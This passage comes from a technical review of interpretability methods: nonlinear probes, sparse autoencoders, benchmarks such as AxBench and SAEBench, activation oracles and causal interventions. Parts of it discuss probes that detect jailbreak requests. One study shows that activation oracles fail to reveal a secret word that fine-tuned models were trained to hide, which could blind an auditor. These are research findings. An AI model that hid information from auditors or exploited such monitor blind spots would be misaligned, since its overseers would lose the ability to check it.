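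Part of the 5.4-point gain from combining layers may come from training on labelled texts of the same kind as the test texts. The layer probes for this task were trained on answers to questions and tested on general replies, but the model that combines the layers was trained on about 2,250 validation texts, which were general replies.

On HaluEval answers, where the training and test texts were of the same kind, combined logistic regression reached 93.5 ± 0.2, and a detector with RFMs in both stages 93.8 ± 0.2.

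The best score on general replies, 84.6%, came from RFM directions combined by a linear regression. This detector is linear at test time because it only computes a weighted sum of activations from all the layers. The kernel was used only to help choose the directions. Beaglehole and colleagues see their results as further evidence that many concepts correspond to directions or low-dimensional subspaces.

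### Harmful, toxic and untruthful text

The study reports F1 scores without error bars for all three models on the other three tasks. On average across these nine cases, RFM directions scored 0.011 higher than linear ones on the best single layer and 0.005 higher when a linear regression combined the layers. Combining layers raised the average score of the linear directions by 0.035.

The averages combine opposite results from different tasks. On AgentHarm, single-layer RFMs did better than linear regression in all three models, by 0.03 to 0.18. On ToxicChat, they did worse in all three, by 0.05 to 0.08. The differences on TruthGen were at most 0.01.

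These tables don't include the difference-in-means method, so they can't show whether an RFM detects anything that the simplest supervised direction would miss. They do include a method based on PCA of paired differences, which scored 77.3% on HaluEval answers, far below every supervised probe.

### When a random direction is a good detector

Some concepts are so easy to detect that testing on them can't distinguish good methods from bad ones. For 11 concepts, such as whether a prompt asks for C++ or Python, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, projected activations onto a single direction in each block of a model and fitted a linear classifier to the resulting number. In Llama-3.1-8B, RFM directions were 99.1% accurate at the best block, but random directions reached 90.1%.

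A short calculation explains why random directions do so well. Suppose the two classes' average activations are a distance $\delta$ apart, and individual activations lie at a typical distance $s$ from their class average. Along a random direction in $d$ dimensions, both the shift between classes and the spread within them shrink by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, so their ratio doesn't depend on $d$. If the projections are normally distributed, the average accuracy is

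$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi \arctan\frac{\delta}{2s} .$$

Random directions had an average accuracy of 66.5% across all blocks in this model, which corresponds to $\delta \approx 1.1\,s$. The best of 32 independent random directions, one per block, would then be about 91% accurate, close to the observed 90.1%. For Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 blocks, the same calculation gives 87%, and the observed accuracy was 86.9%. Choosing the best block is therefore enough to make mediocre random directions look like good detectors.

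Accuracy averaged over blocks measures the learned directions better, and the RFM's lead is much larger there, at 95.1% against 66.5%. But the classes are so far apart that a difference in means would probably also do well, and Hsu and colleagues did not include one in this detection test.

### Other nonlinear probes

*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) makes a fairer comparison between an RFM and a linear probe. Three language models received multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to one of the answers, and reasoned in writing before answering. When a model chose the hinted answer, each probe predicted whether the model would have chosen it without the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin tuned the settings of both the RFM and the linear probe, a ridge regression, on validation data.

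The RFM ranked the cases better than the linear probe in most combinations of model, dataset and type of hint. Its advantage was clearest before the model had written any reasoning. At the end of the reasoning, the linear probe did better for Llama, while the RFM did better for Qwen and Gemma.

The kernel's larger advantage before the reasoning may arise because the label depends on whether the hinted option matches the one the model would have preferred. This match is an interaction between the two options, so if the activations represent both options but not yet the match, a kernel can compute it from them but a linear probe can't. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

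Nonlinear probes can also outperform linear ones by a wide margin for reasons unrelated to the network being probed. Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho (2026), in *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings*, probed a network that represents sounds and texts in a shared space. They compared a linear probe, a network with 64 hidden units, and kernel ridge regression on five collections of noise, speech and music. The table gives the range of $R^2$ over these collections.

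| Property | Linear | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Reverberation time | 0.67 to 0.95 | 0.75 to 0.99 |
| Loudness | 0.76 to 0.99 | 0.88 to 1.00 |
| Average frequency, in hertz | below −1 to 0.43 | 0.60 to 1.00 |
| Average frequency, in semitones | 0.36 to 0.97 | 0.70 to 1.00 |

The last two rows describe the same property of the same sounds, because semitones are a logarithmic scale of frequency. On this scale, the kernel's advantage ranges from 0.03 to 0.34. Martel and colleagues conclude that frequency in hertz needs a nonlinear probe, partly because the network receives its input on a roughly logarithmic frequency scale.

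The linear scores below −1 also suggest a simpler problem, that training did not find a good linear fit. A linear probe can always score about 0 by setting its weights to zero and predicting the average. The optimiser moves each weight by at most roughly 0.001 per step, so in the roughly 10,600 training steps on one music collection, no weight could move by much more than 11. If the embeddings have length 1, the probe's output could then hardly exceed 250, whereas the average frequency of music is typically a few thousand hertz.

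The linear probe's mean error on that collection was 2,930 hertz, about what we would expect if its predictions stayed near zero. It did best on the two largest collections, which allowed the most training steps. The small network can reach high values more easily because it multiplies two layers of weights, and the kernel probe can be solved exactly, without gradual training. Solving the linear regression exactly, as Mirtaheri and Belkin did, would remove the problem.

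*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield et al., 2026) proposes probes that add polynomial terms one order at a time and calculate the higher-order terms only for ambiguous inputs. In four language models with up to 30 billion parameters, these probes matched or beat small neural networks of the same size at detecting harmful prompts. This result compares two kinds of nonlinear probe, but the design also makes it easy to measure how much each order adds to a linear probe.

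Linear baselines may be hard to beat because linear probes can already read so much of the information in the representations. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* found that representations of six scientific topics were linearly separable in 11 models. Differences between training and deployment may also matter more than the choice of probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing probes generalise poorly from short inputs to long ones.

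### A sparse autoencoder with interactions

An ordinary sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation by adding up the directions of its active latents. In *PolySAE*, Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) argue that such a sum can't describe meanings that arise from combining concepts, such as "Starbucks". A linear dictionary can give the company its own latent, but this hides its relation to "star" and "coffee". It can instead activate the latents for "star" and "coffee" together, but then it can't distinguish the company from a text that merely mentions both.

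PolySAE keeps the usual encoder, so each latent still responds to one direction in activation space. It changes the decoder to

$$\hat a = c + A z + \lambda_2 B (z \otimes z) + \lambda_3 \Gamma (z \otimes z \otimes z) ,$$

where $z \otimes z$ lists the products of all pairs of latents, $z \otimes z \otimes z$ lists the products of all triples, and $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ are learned numbers. When the "star" and "coffee" latents are both active, the decoder can add a further direction that neither latent adds alone. This is an interaction in the sense used for input variables, except that the output is a vector.

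With 16,384 latents there are 134 million pairs, and giving each its own direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would take about $10^{11}$ parameters. PolySAE therefore compresses the latents to a short vector $U^\top z$ with, for example, 64 entries. It squares each entry and turns the result back into an activation with a matrix $C$. If $u_i$ is the row of $U$ for latent $i$, the direction for latents $i$ and $j$ is

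$$C\,(u_i * u_j) ,$$

where $*$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The triples work in the same way with three rows. For GPT-2, this adds only about 3% to the size of the autoencoder. In exchange, the directions for all pairs must lie in one 64-dimensional subspace, and the autoencoder can't adjust one pair without affecting others.

### What PolySAE improves

Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAE and ordinary autoencoders on four language models, with three sparsity rules for each. Both types had about the same reconstruction error. They also tested how well a single latent could predict labels such as a text's topic or language. Averaged over the 12 combinations, PolySAE raised F1 by 8.3 percentage points. The gains were largest for GPT-2, at 10.8 to 12.3 points, and smallest for one Gemma autoencoder, at 0.7.

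PolySAE's advantage is smaller when the probe can use more latents. With five latents, its average lead falls to 5.5 points, and the ordinary autoencoder leads by 7.0 points for Gemma with the TopK rule. Koromilas and colleagues interpret PolySAE's smaller gain from extra latents as a sign that it concentrates each concept in fewer of them. This concentration is useful for labelling latents, but it doesn't mean that PolySAE finds information that the ordinary autoencoder misses. The comparison also lacks a linear probe on the original activations.

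The probes use only the latents, which come from the same kind of encoder in both designs, so the interaction terms can help only by changing which latents the encoder learns. PolySAE also forces the columns of $U$, which its linear part shares, to be orthonormal. In GPT-2, adding this constraint to a decoder that already had interactions raised F1 from 75.0 to 77.9. Training the constrained decoder with $\lambda_2 = \lambda_3 = 0$ would show how much of the remaining gain comes from interactions.

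PolySAE's latents also separated the classes by a distance 2 to 10 times larger. This distance is proportional to the size of the latents' values, so larger values alone can increase it.

### Interactions and co-occurrence

An interaction term might only reflect which latents tend to be active together. To test this, Koromilas and colleagues compared the length of the learned direction for each pair of latents in GPT-2 with how often the two were active on the same token. The correlation was 0.06. For an ordinary autoencoder, the correlation between the latents' covariance and their co-occurrence was 0.82.

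The low correlation makes it unlikely that PolySAE's interaction strengths merely reflect co-occurrence, but covariance's correlation of 0.82 is not a fair comparison. Covariance is calculated from the same activations as co-occurrence, so the two are bound to be related, while the interaction strengths depend only on the decoder's weights. Random weights would also give a correlation near zero, so the low correlation doesn't show that the interactions are meaningful.

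Koromilas and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to rate how well each interaction matched the combined meaning of its two latents. About 12% of the 70,000 pairs with substantial interactions (8,550) scored above 0.9. Pairs such as "star" and "coffee" or "genetic" and "mod" are convincing examples, but the rate needs a comparison with randomly matched pairs. In a steering test on 27 combined concepts, PolySAE did better than an ordinary autoencoder on 21. However, the test added the two latents' separate directions, so it did not test the interaction direction itself.

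### Whether the probe or the network does the computation

Suppose a layer has two units, $a$ and $b$, which are each $+1$ or $-1$ at random. A kernel probe can predict the product $ab$ perfectly, while a linear probe is right half the time. But the kernel probe can multiply $a$ and $b$ itself, so its success doesn't mean that the network represents the product. The later layers might use $a$ and $b$ for separate purposes.

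A more flexible probe, or one trained on more labels, can compute more for itself. If the activations retain all the information in the input, a sufficiently flexible probe can in principle predict anything that follows from the input, including properties the network never computes. A linear probe can compute much less, but control tasks show that it can still memorise arbitrary labels for common words.

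Even information that is easy to read may not determine the output. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained RFM probes to identify, at the end of a model's reasoning, which option had been hinted. The probes were more than 86% accurate for Qwen and Gemma, and accuracy remained high when the model did not choose the hinted option. Goodfire, an interpretability company, similarly reports that activations carry signals about hallucinations that models don't seem to use properly.

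A probe's failure can also be misleading. On one dataset, Mirtaheri and Belkin could identify the hint from a middle layer of Qwen with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning and 95% near the end. In between, accuracy was close to the 25% expected by chance. The model still had access to the hint, because later tokens could retrieve it from the prompt through attention.

For detecting hallucinations, it doesn't matter whether the probe or the network does the last step of the computation, as long as the detector works on new inputs. To support a claim about the network's features, an analyst can train linear probes on later layers. If the product $ab$ becomes linearly readable there, but not in the same network with random weights, training has probably taught the network to compute it. Testing whether the output depends on the product still requires changing the product and measuring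 the effect on the output.

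## Sparse autoencoders compared with probes and prompts

Sparse autoencoders became the most widely used way to break activations into features when there was still little evidence that they outperformed simpler tools on any practical task. Researchers judged them mostly by reconstruction error and by how easily someone could name the latents. In 2025, several groups tested them on tasks that a linear probe or a prompt can also do, and the results made some of the method's main developers less optimistic about it.

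### Probing on 113 datasets

For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B and trained probes on the last token's activations at layer 20, where ordinary probes worked best.

The autoencoder probe is a version of sparse probing that fits a logistic regression to 16 or 128 latents instead of one. It was compared with five methods that used the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The settings for each of these five were chosen from ten options. Each method was scored by the probability that it ranks a positive example above a negative one.

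Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding autoencoder probes helps an analyst who already has the five methods. For each dataset, the analyst picks the method with the best validation score, and only that method's test score counts. With up to 1,024 training examples, an autoencoder probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding these probes slightly lowered the average test score. Adding a method can lower the test score because validation scores are noisy, and with more methods to choose from, the best validation score is more likely to be due to chance.

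Autoencoder probes brought no average improvement at any setting when Kantamneni and colleagues varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. They ran these tests because autoencoders might help more when labels are poor, since a probe limited to a few meaningful latents has less room to fit noise. In a third experiment, they flipped up to half of the training labels. Because the validation labels were also wrong, they compared logistic regression directly with a 128-latent probe, and the autoencoder again had no advantage.

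Autoencoder probes also did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", the best latent scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after they were translated into French, because it did not activate on the French phrase at all.

Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a small advantage for autoencoder probes that used each latent's highest value over all the tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues used this method, the share of datasets on which the autoencoder won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the competing probes still used only the last token. When those probes also combined information from all tokens, using learned weights, the autoencoder's share fell to 8.7%. The percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, so they are imprecise. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same project,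 describes this as a pattern in which promising results for autoencoders kept disappearing when the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline.

### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results in 2025 on a single safety task. The probes classified user requests to Gemma 2 9B as harmful or harmless, including requests with a jailbreak, text meant to get past the model's refusals. The data also contained harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The team trained the probes on 4,046 examples, and the main test used 3,850 examples from other datasets with new jailbreaks.

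A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe on a single latent couldn't even fit the training data. A probe on about 20 latents could, and it did well on similar requests, but it was clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. This probe could use every direction instead of a limited number of latents, but it still did significantly worse on new jailbreaks than a probe on the original activations. The autoencoder had therefore lost some relevant information, which fits the finding by Engels and colleagues that reconstruction errors contain regular structure.

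The result doesn't show why the autoencoder had no good latent for harmful intent. Smith and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may have failed to learn a concept that the model represents, or that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the linear probe may combine many concepts.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting a concept in a text and for steering a model towards it. It used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from descriptions that a language model had written for latents in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of autoencoders.

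The supervised methods received the same 144 training examples for each concept, half of them positive. The detection test included difficult negatives that used a related word in a different sense. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. Wu and colleagues chose each method's steering strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

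| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen with training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
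| PCA on positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |

LoRA trains a small addition to the model's weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction for both tasks. For detection, prompting means asking a separate language model to rate the text.

Most of the autoencoder's weakness at detection came from the descriptions. Using the training examples to choose a latent raised its score from 0.695 to 0.917, closing 90% of the gap to difference in means. The task is also a poor test of hidden representations, because a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914.

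Better-chosen latents did not improve steering. The linear probe steered worse than the autoencoder, despite its excellent detection score. As in the four-sentence example, the best direction for detecting a property is not necessarily a good one for changing it. Difference in means steered better than the autoencoder on average, but beat it on only 58.7% of concepts, counting ties as half, while prompting beat it on 94.5%.

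In *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected latents by how well they matched the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They kept up to 50 latents per forum and tuned the steering strength separately for each. On several forums, steering with the autoencoder then worked about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but overall it still worked less well than prompting.

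This comparison favours the autoencoder, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts and the autoencoder's from a selected set of common topics. Prompting also scored higher on the new topics, so LoRA might have too, but Jørgensen and Hansen did not rerun LoRA or difference in means on those topics. Their results show that AxBench underestimated what well-chosen latents can do, but choosing them took labelled data, which removes part of the reason for using an unsupervised method.

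### What SAEBench measures

The most common benchmark for autoencoders serves a different purpose, which is to compare them with one another. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, evaluated more than 200 autoencoders on eight measures. Three of them, automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing, are the tests that Korznikov and colleagues used on frozen autoencoders. The other five are:

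- *Loss recovered* is the share of the model's predictive ability that survives when the reconstruction replaces the activation.
- *Feature absorption* looks for gaps in a latent. A latent for words starting with S might miss some of them because other latents have taken them over.
- *Unlearning* tests whether suppressing some latents removes the model's knowledge of a subject such as biology but leaves other knowledge intact.
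- *Spurious correlation removal* starts with a probe that has learned a misleading cue, such as gender when predicting profession, and tests whether deleting a few latents removes the cue's influence.
- *Targeted probe perturbation* tests whether deleting the latents for one class damages only that class's probe.

Autoencoders that reconstructed activations better did not reliably score better on the other measures. Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed activations slightly worse than other designs but did best on several tests of whether latents separate concepts. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods outperform autoencoders on several of the tasks. A high score therefore means that an autoencoder is better than other autoencoders, but not necessarily better than a linear probe.

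Some of the measures are also unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested six of the suite's evaluations on autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B and on synthetic data with known features. With 500 latents deleted, scores on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell as the autoencoders trained, as if training made them worse. Even at its usual setting of ten latents, spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect autoencoder, built from the true feature directions of the synthetic data, below 11 of 35 trained ones.

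The most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing, added later to SAEBench, that uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. With one latent per probe, a single run can reliably separate two autoencoders whose scores differ by 0.004, compared with 0.035 for the original version. Even so, it did not distinguish variants of the same design well. A probing score with low noise also may not measure the quality of the dictionary, since autoencoders with frozen random directions score almost as well as fully trained ones.

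### Why gains on SAEBench may not carry over

Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, tried two changes to the usual sparse autoencoder design. The first discards directions that have little effect on later layers. They estimated how small changes at one layer of Gemma-2-2B affect the final residual stream, averaged over many texts, and kept the 1,536 of 2,304 directions with the largest effects. The second is a new kind of autoencoder that first applies a learned linear transformation, then uses the same unit vectors to detect latents and to rebuild the activation.

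The new autoencoders beat the available ones on SAEBench's original probing tasks at both layers tested. They improved the score only marginally on the 113 datasets, where an existing Matryoshka autoencoder of the same size did better at layer 20. Keeping only the influential directions added little to the new design.

The difference may arise partly because SAEBench's 36 probing tasks come from only eight datasets. They cover professions in biographies, product reviews, programming languages, news topics and European languages. The same designs probably do well on tasks from the same dataset, so a consistent gain over 36 tasks is weaker evidence than it seems. The original test also averages latents over all the tokens in a text, which suits properties such as language that are present throughout. Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks are more varied, and their main experiments used only the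 last token. The gain may be real for broad topics but not for properties such as logical entailment.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight sparse autoencoder designs, published between October 2023 and December 2024, on the 113 datasets. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Noroozi and colleagues also report that their autoencoder beats the original "dense" activations on SAEBench. This is consistent with Kantamneni and colleagues' findings, because the two studies use the raw activations differently. Noroozi and colleagues' probe uses at most 32 individual units, while an ordinary linear probe uses all 2,304. Individual units have no special status in the residual stream, so a probe restricted to a few of them is a weak baseline. The result shows that the autoencoder concentrates information about these topics in fewer numbers, which helps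 an analyst who wants a short list of latents to read. PolySAE's probing gains have the same limitation.

### Finding concepts that nobody has labelled

All these tests start with a known concept and labelled examples, the conditions in which a supervised probe should do best. An autoencoder needs neither, and may reveal something the analyst would not have thought to look for. In a 2026 position paper, which Noroozi and colleagues cite, Peng and colleagues argue that this is the main use of autoencoders, despite their weaknesses at steering.

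Sparse autoencoder latents have helped researchers find flaws in datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues examined a latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as acceptable or not. Many of the sentences where the latent's activation conflicted with the label were in fact ungrammatical. The researchers then took the majority verdict of three language models on a sample of 1,000 sentences, and it differed from the label in 25% of cases. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, another latent was active mainly on punctuation. From this, the researchers noticed that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space, so a probe could score well without learning anything about style.

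Simple methods found the same problems. Logistic regression picked out mislabelled sentences in CoLA. The classifier trained to recognise AI text responded most strongly to punctuation when the researchers ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text.

The grammar latent outperformed logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, but this comparison favours classifiers that fit the original labels less closely, because a classifier is right about a mislabelled sentence exactly when it disagrees with the original label. Random guessing would get half of these sentences right. The two methods were about equally accurate overall, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

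Smith and colleagues used sparse autoencoder latents to discover that formatting, such as a closing bracket at the end, revealed which of their requests were harmful. They corrected this before comparing the methods, which helped the linear probe because it might otherwise have learned the formatting. They think they could probably have found the problem without an autoencoder, given more time.

These cases don't settle whether autoencoders are better at discovery. The researchers applied logistic regression to CoLA and the AI texts after they had learned from the latents what to look for, which makes a problem easier to find. Public collections of latents with ready-made descriptions also save time. The datasets in all three cases already had labels, so none of the cases tested autoencoders on unlabelled data, where they should have the clearest advantage.

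AxBench's PCA result comes closest to comparing sparse autoencoders with a simple unsupervised method. PCA scored 0.652 at detecting concepts, and the autoencoder scored 0.695. Each had an advantage, because PCA received positive examples of each concept, while the list of concepts came from the autoencoder's own latents. But the task was to detect concepts that had already been named, so it did not test discovery. To test discovery directly, researchers could hide several properties in a collection of texts, then give some analysts autoencoder latents and others principal components or clusters. They would give both groups equal time and count how many of the properties each group found.

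The result of any such search also needs to be checked on new texts, because some latents in a large dictionary may match by chance. Suppose an analyst compares ten texts of one kind with ten of another. A latent with random values has a 1 in 92,378 chance of separating the two groups perfectly, whichever group has the higher values. Among 131,072 independent latents of this kind, we would expect one or two to do so. Real latents are zero on most inputs, which makes perfect separation rarer, but a striking match in a small sample may still be a coincidence.

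### What laboratories have chosen

After their results on harmful requests, Smith and colleagues gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority at Google DeepMind. They kept the method for exploring puzzling model behaviour and debugging datasets, and pointed to linear probes as a way to monitor models that takes little compute. They also cited negative results from other groups, including those of Kantamneni and Wu, and said their own results alone would not have been enough to change their priorities.

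*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, December 2025) describes a broader change in the same team's approach. The team now chooses tasks with measurable outcomes that bear on safety, instead of trying to reverse-engineer models completely. One of Nanda's examples is Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model can detect that it is being tested, where simple steering worked better than complex methods.

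Anthropic has also developed tools that turn activations into words. The J-lens, introduced in July 2026, estimates how an activation at one layer tends to affect the final layer, and lists the tokens that the activation makes more likely. Noroozi and colleagues took their measure of influential directions from this work. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders use one model to describe an activation in ordinary language and another to try to rebuild the activation from the description.

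The rebuilding step provides a check on the description, because leaving out something that strongly affects the activation makes the reconstruction worse. But if the check uses ordinary squared error, it has the same weakness as explained variance, because omitting a low-variance feature barely increases the error.

An activation oracle is a language model, usually a fine-tuned copy of the model under study, that receives activations along with a question about them and answers in words. The analyst doesn't need to train a new probe for every question, but the oracle's answers depend on what it learned in training as well as on the activations.

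In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) tested this by training copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret, such as "leaf" or "moon". Some copies gave hints, and others refused to help. They then trained oracles on activations from the original model or from one of these copies, and asked each oracle to name the secret word.

Oracles trained on copies with the same secret word as the copy being tested were the worst at identifying that word. For copies that gave hints and had trained only on this game, these oracles named the exact word 35% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on copies with a different secret and 94% for the oracle trained on the original model. Accepting close associations raised the three figures to 51%, 86% and 99%. When the copies had learned to refuse, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them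 were smaller.

Bersia and Gaintseva could still decode the word from the oracle's own activations, and they traced the failure to the middle and later layers, where the oracle converts its input into an answer. A likely explanation is that the secret left a similar trace in nearly all the activations the oracle saw during training, whatever the question, so the oracle learned to ignore it. An auditor who trains an oracle on a suspect model could therefore make it unable to detect what the model always hides. In this experiment, the oracle trained on the original model performed better.

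## Experiments that change the activations

Probes, sparse autoencoders and oracles show what someone can read from the activations, but not what the network uses. Suppose all the questions in an analyst's texts are long and all the statements are short. Any direction that separates questions from statements then also separates long sentences from short ones, and more texts of the same kind won't show which property the output depends on. The analyst can instead intervene by changing the activation along one direction, keeping everything else the same, and running the remaining layers. Any change in the output is then due to the edit.

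However, the edited activation may be one that the network never produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found this problem with three common kinds of edit: adding a difference in means, substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping part of an activation between two inputs. Their simplest example is a layer with three ReLU units,

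$$\sigma(0.75x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 0.5x_4 - 0.5), \qquad \sigma(x_2 - 0.5), \qquad \sigma(x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4),$$

which assigns an input to class A if the units' sum is positive. Class A consists of $(1,0,1,0)$, which activates the first unit, and $(0,1,1,0)$, which activates the second. Class B consists of $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$, which activate none.

The difference in means is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding it to $(0,0,1,0)$ changes the answer from B to A, as intended. But the first two units stay at zero, and the whole effect comes from the third, which no natural input activates, so the edit relies on a mechanism that the network never otherwise uses.

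### Testing for hidden pathways

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted dormant pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway had a threshold just above the highest value that any test prompt produced, so it stayed inactive until an intervention triggered it. Switching the pathways off showed which successful interventions had depended on them.

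Checking whether an edited activation was close to natural ones did not reveal which edits succeeded through a planted pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance to the nearest natural activation scored 0.21 to 0.46 at identifying these edits, where 0.5 is chance. They were often closer to natural activations than edits that succeeded through the model's own mechanism were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit can be enough to trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger one.

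A test on later layers was more successful. It restricts each unit to the range it has on natural inputs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed units outside their normal range. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

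Methods that search for an effective edit are especially likely to exploit hidden pathways. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction so that replacing one input's activation component along it with a second input's makes the model give the second input's answer. On the pronoun task, 81–100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on planted pathways of the kind the test detects well.

In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on units outside their normal range. The exception was a version of DAS that could not use the most obvious directions, where about 30% of successes on subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B looked suspicious. But the same check caught at most 2.6% of the planted pathways that kept units in range, so passing this check does not rule out hidden pathways.

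### Removing several latents at once

Explanations and steering often combine several latents and assume that their effects add up. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested this assumption in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, published in October 2026. For each prompt, they took the 16 latents with the largest activations at one layer and token. Latent $i$, with value $z_i$ and dictionary direction $d_i$, contributes $z_i d_i$ to the activation $h$. To keep only a subset $S$ of the 16, they used

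$$h(S) = h - \sum_{i \notin S} z_i d_i .$$

Everything else stays in place, including the autoencoder's reconstruction error, so keeping all 16 gives the original activation. The output $g(S)$ is usually a logit difference, which is the logit of the correct next word minus the logit of a wrong one.

Sixteen latents have 65,536 subsets. Ma and colleagues sampled 384 per prompt, fitted two models to 256 of them and tested the models on the other 128. The single-effect model has a constant and one number for each latent that is kept. The pairwise model adds 120 numbers, one for each pair of latents that are kept together. The SAE additivity residual (SAR) is the share of the output's variance that the best model with terms of up to $r$ latents leaves unexplained:

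$$\mathrm{SAR}_r = \frac{E\left[(g(S) - \hat g_r(S))^2\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(g(S))} .$$

In the earlier example, the outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 4, and the interaction is 2. The mean is 1.5 and the variance is 2.25. The best single-effect model predicts −0.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 3.5. Each prediction is off by 0.5, so the mean squared error is 0.25. The residual is therefore $0.25/2.25 = 1/9$, even though the interaction accounts for half of the largest output.

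This fitted model is more accurate than adding up effects measured one at a time. Each latent raises the output by 1 on its own, so adding the effects predicts 2 for both together, when the true value is 4. The mean squared error is then 1, or 44% of the variance. The fitted model gives each latent an effect of 2, the average of its effects with and without the other. A low residual therefore doesn't mean that an analyst can test latents separately and add the results.

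When every subset is equally likely, the improvement from adding pairs is

$$\mathrm{SAR}_1 - \mathrm{SAR}_2 = \frac{1}{16\,\mathrm{Var}(g(S))} \sum_{i<j} \bar\Delta_{ij}^2 ,$$

where $\bar\Delta_{ij}$ is the interaction between latents $i$ and $j$, averaged over all subsets of the others. In the example this is $2^2/(16 \times 2.25) = 1/9$, so pairs explain everything that single effects miss.

### How well single effects and pairs predict the output

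Ma and colleagues used three models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B) and six tasks, including copying a name, recalling a fact and making a verb agree with its subject. Across the 18 combinations of model and task, the median residual for single effects was between 0.015 and 0.082.

One experiment tested whether the latents' directions mattered by replacing the 16 contributions with 16 random mixtures that spanned the same subspace and had the same sum. The original latents had a lower median residual than the mixtures in all 18 settings. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral, the medians were 0.022 for the latents and 0.120 for the mixtures. But the gap was sometimes tiny. When Mistral compared numbers, the medians were 0.065 and 0.066.

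The control matches the mean and covariance of the edited activations when subsets are chosen at random. But unequal contributions from the latents could explain part of the gap. If one latent supplies most of the removable activation, the output may respond to it very nonlinearly, but switching it on and off gives only two results, so a single number fits its effect exactly. The mixtures spread that latent over all 16 pieces, which then interact. A comparison with principal components, or with an autoencoder whose dictionary was frozen at random, would show more clearly what the trained dictionary adds.

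Adding pairs improved predictions in all 18 settings. Mean rank fidelity, the rank correlation between predicted and measured outputs on the test subsets, rose from 0.978 to 0.996. Replacing the 120 pairs with 120 random triples made predictions worse in every setting, so the gain did not come merely from having more coefficients.

Estimation error makes the pairwise model look worse than it is. Fitting 137 coefficients to 256 outputs multiplies the residual by about 2.2, according to a standard regression formula. The formula closely matches the measured drop in the residual, from 0.031 with 160 fitting subsets to 0.009 with 256, and implies that the residual would be about 0.004 without estimation error.

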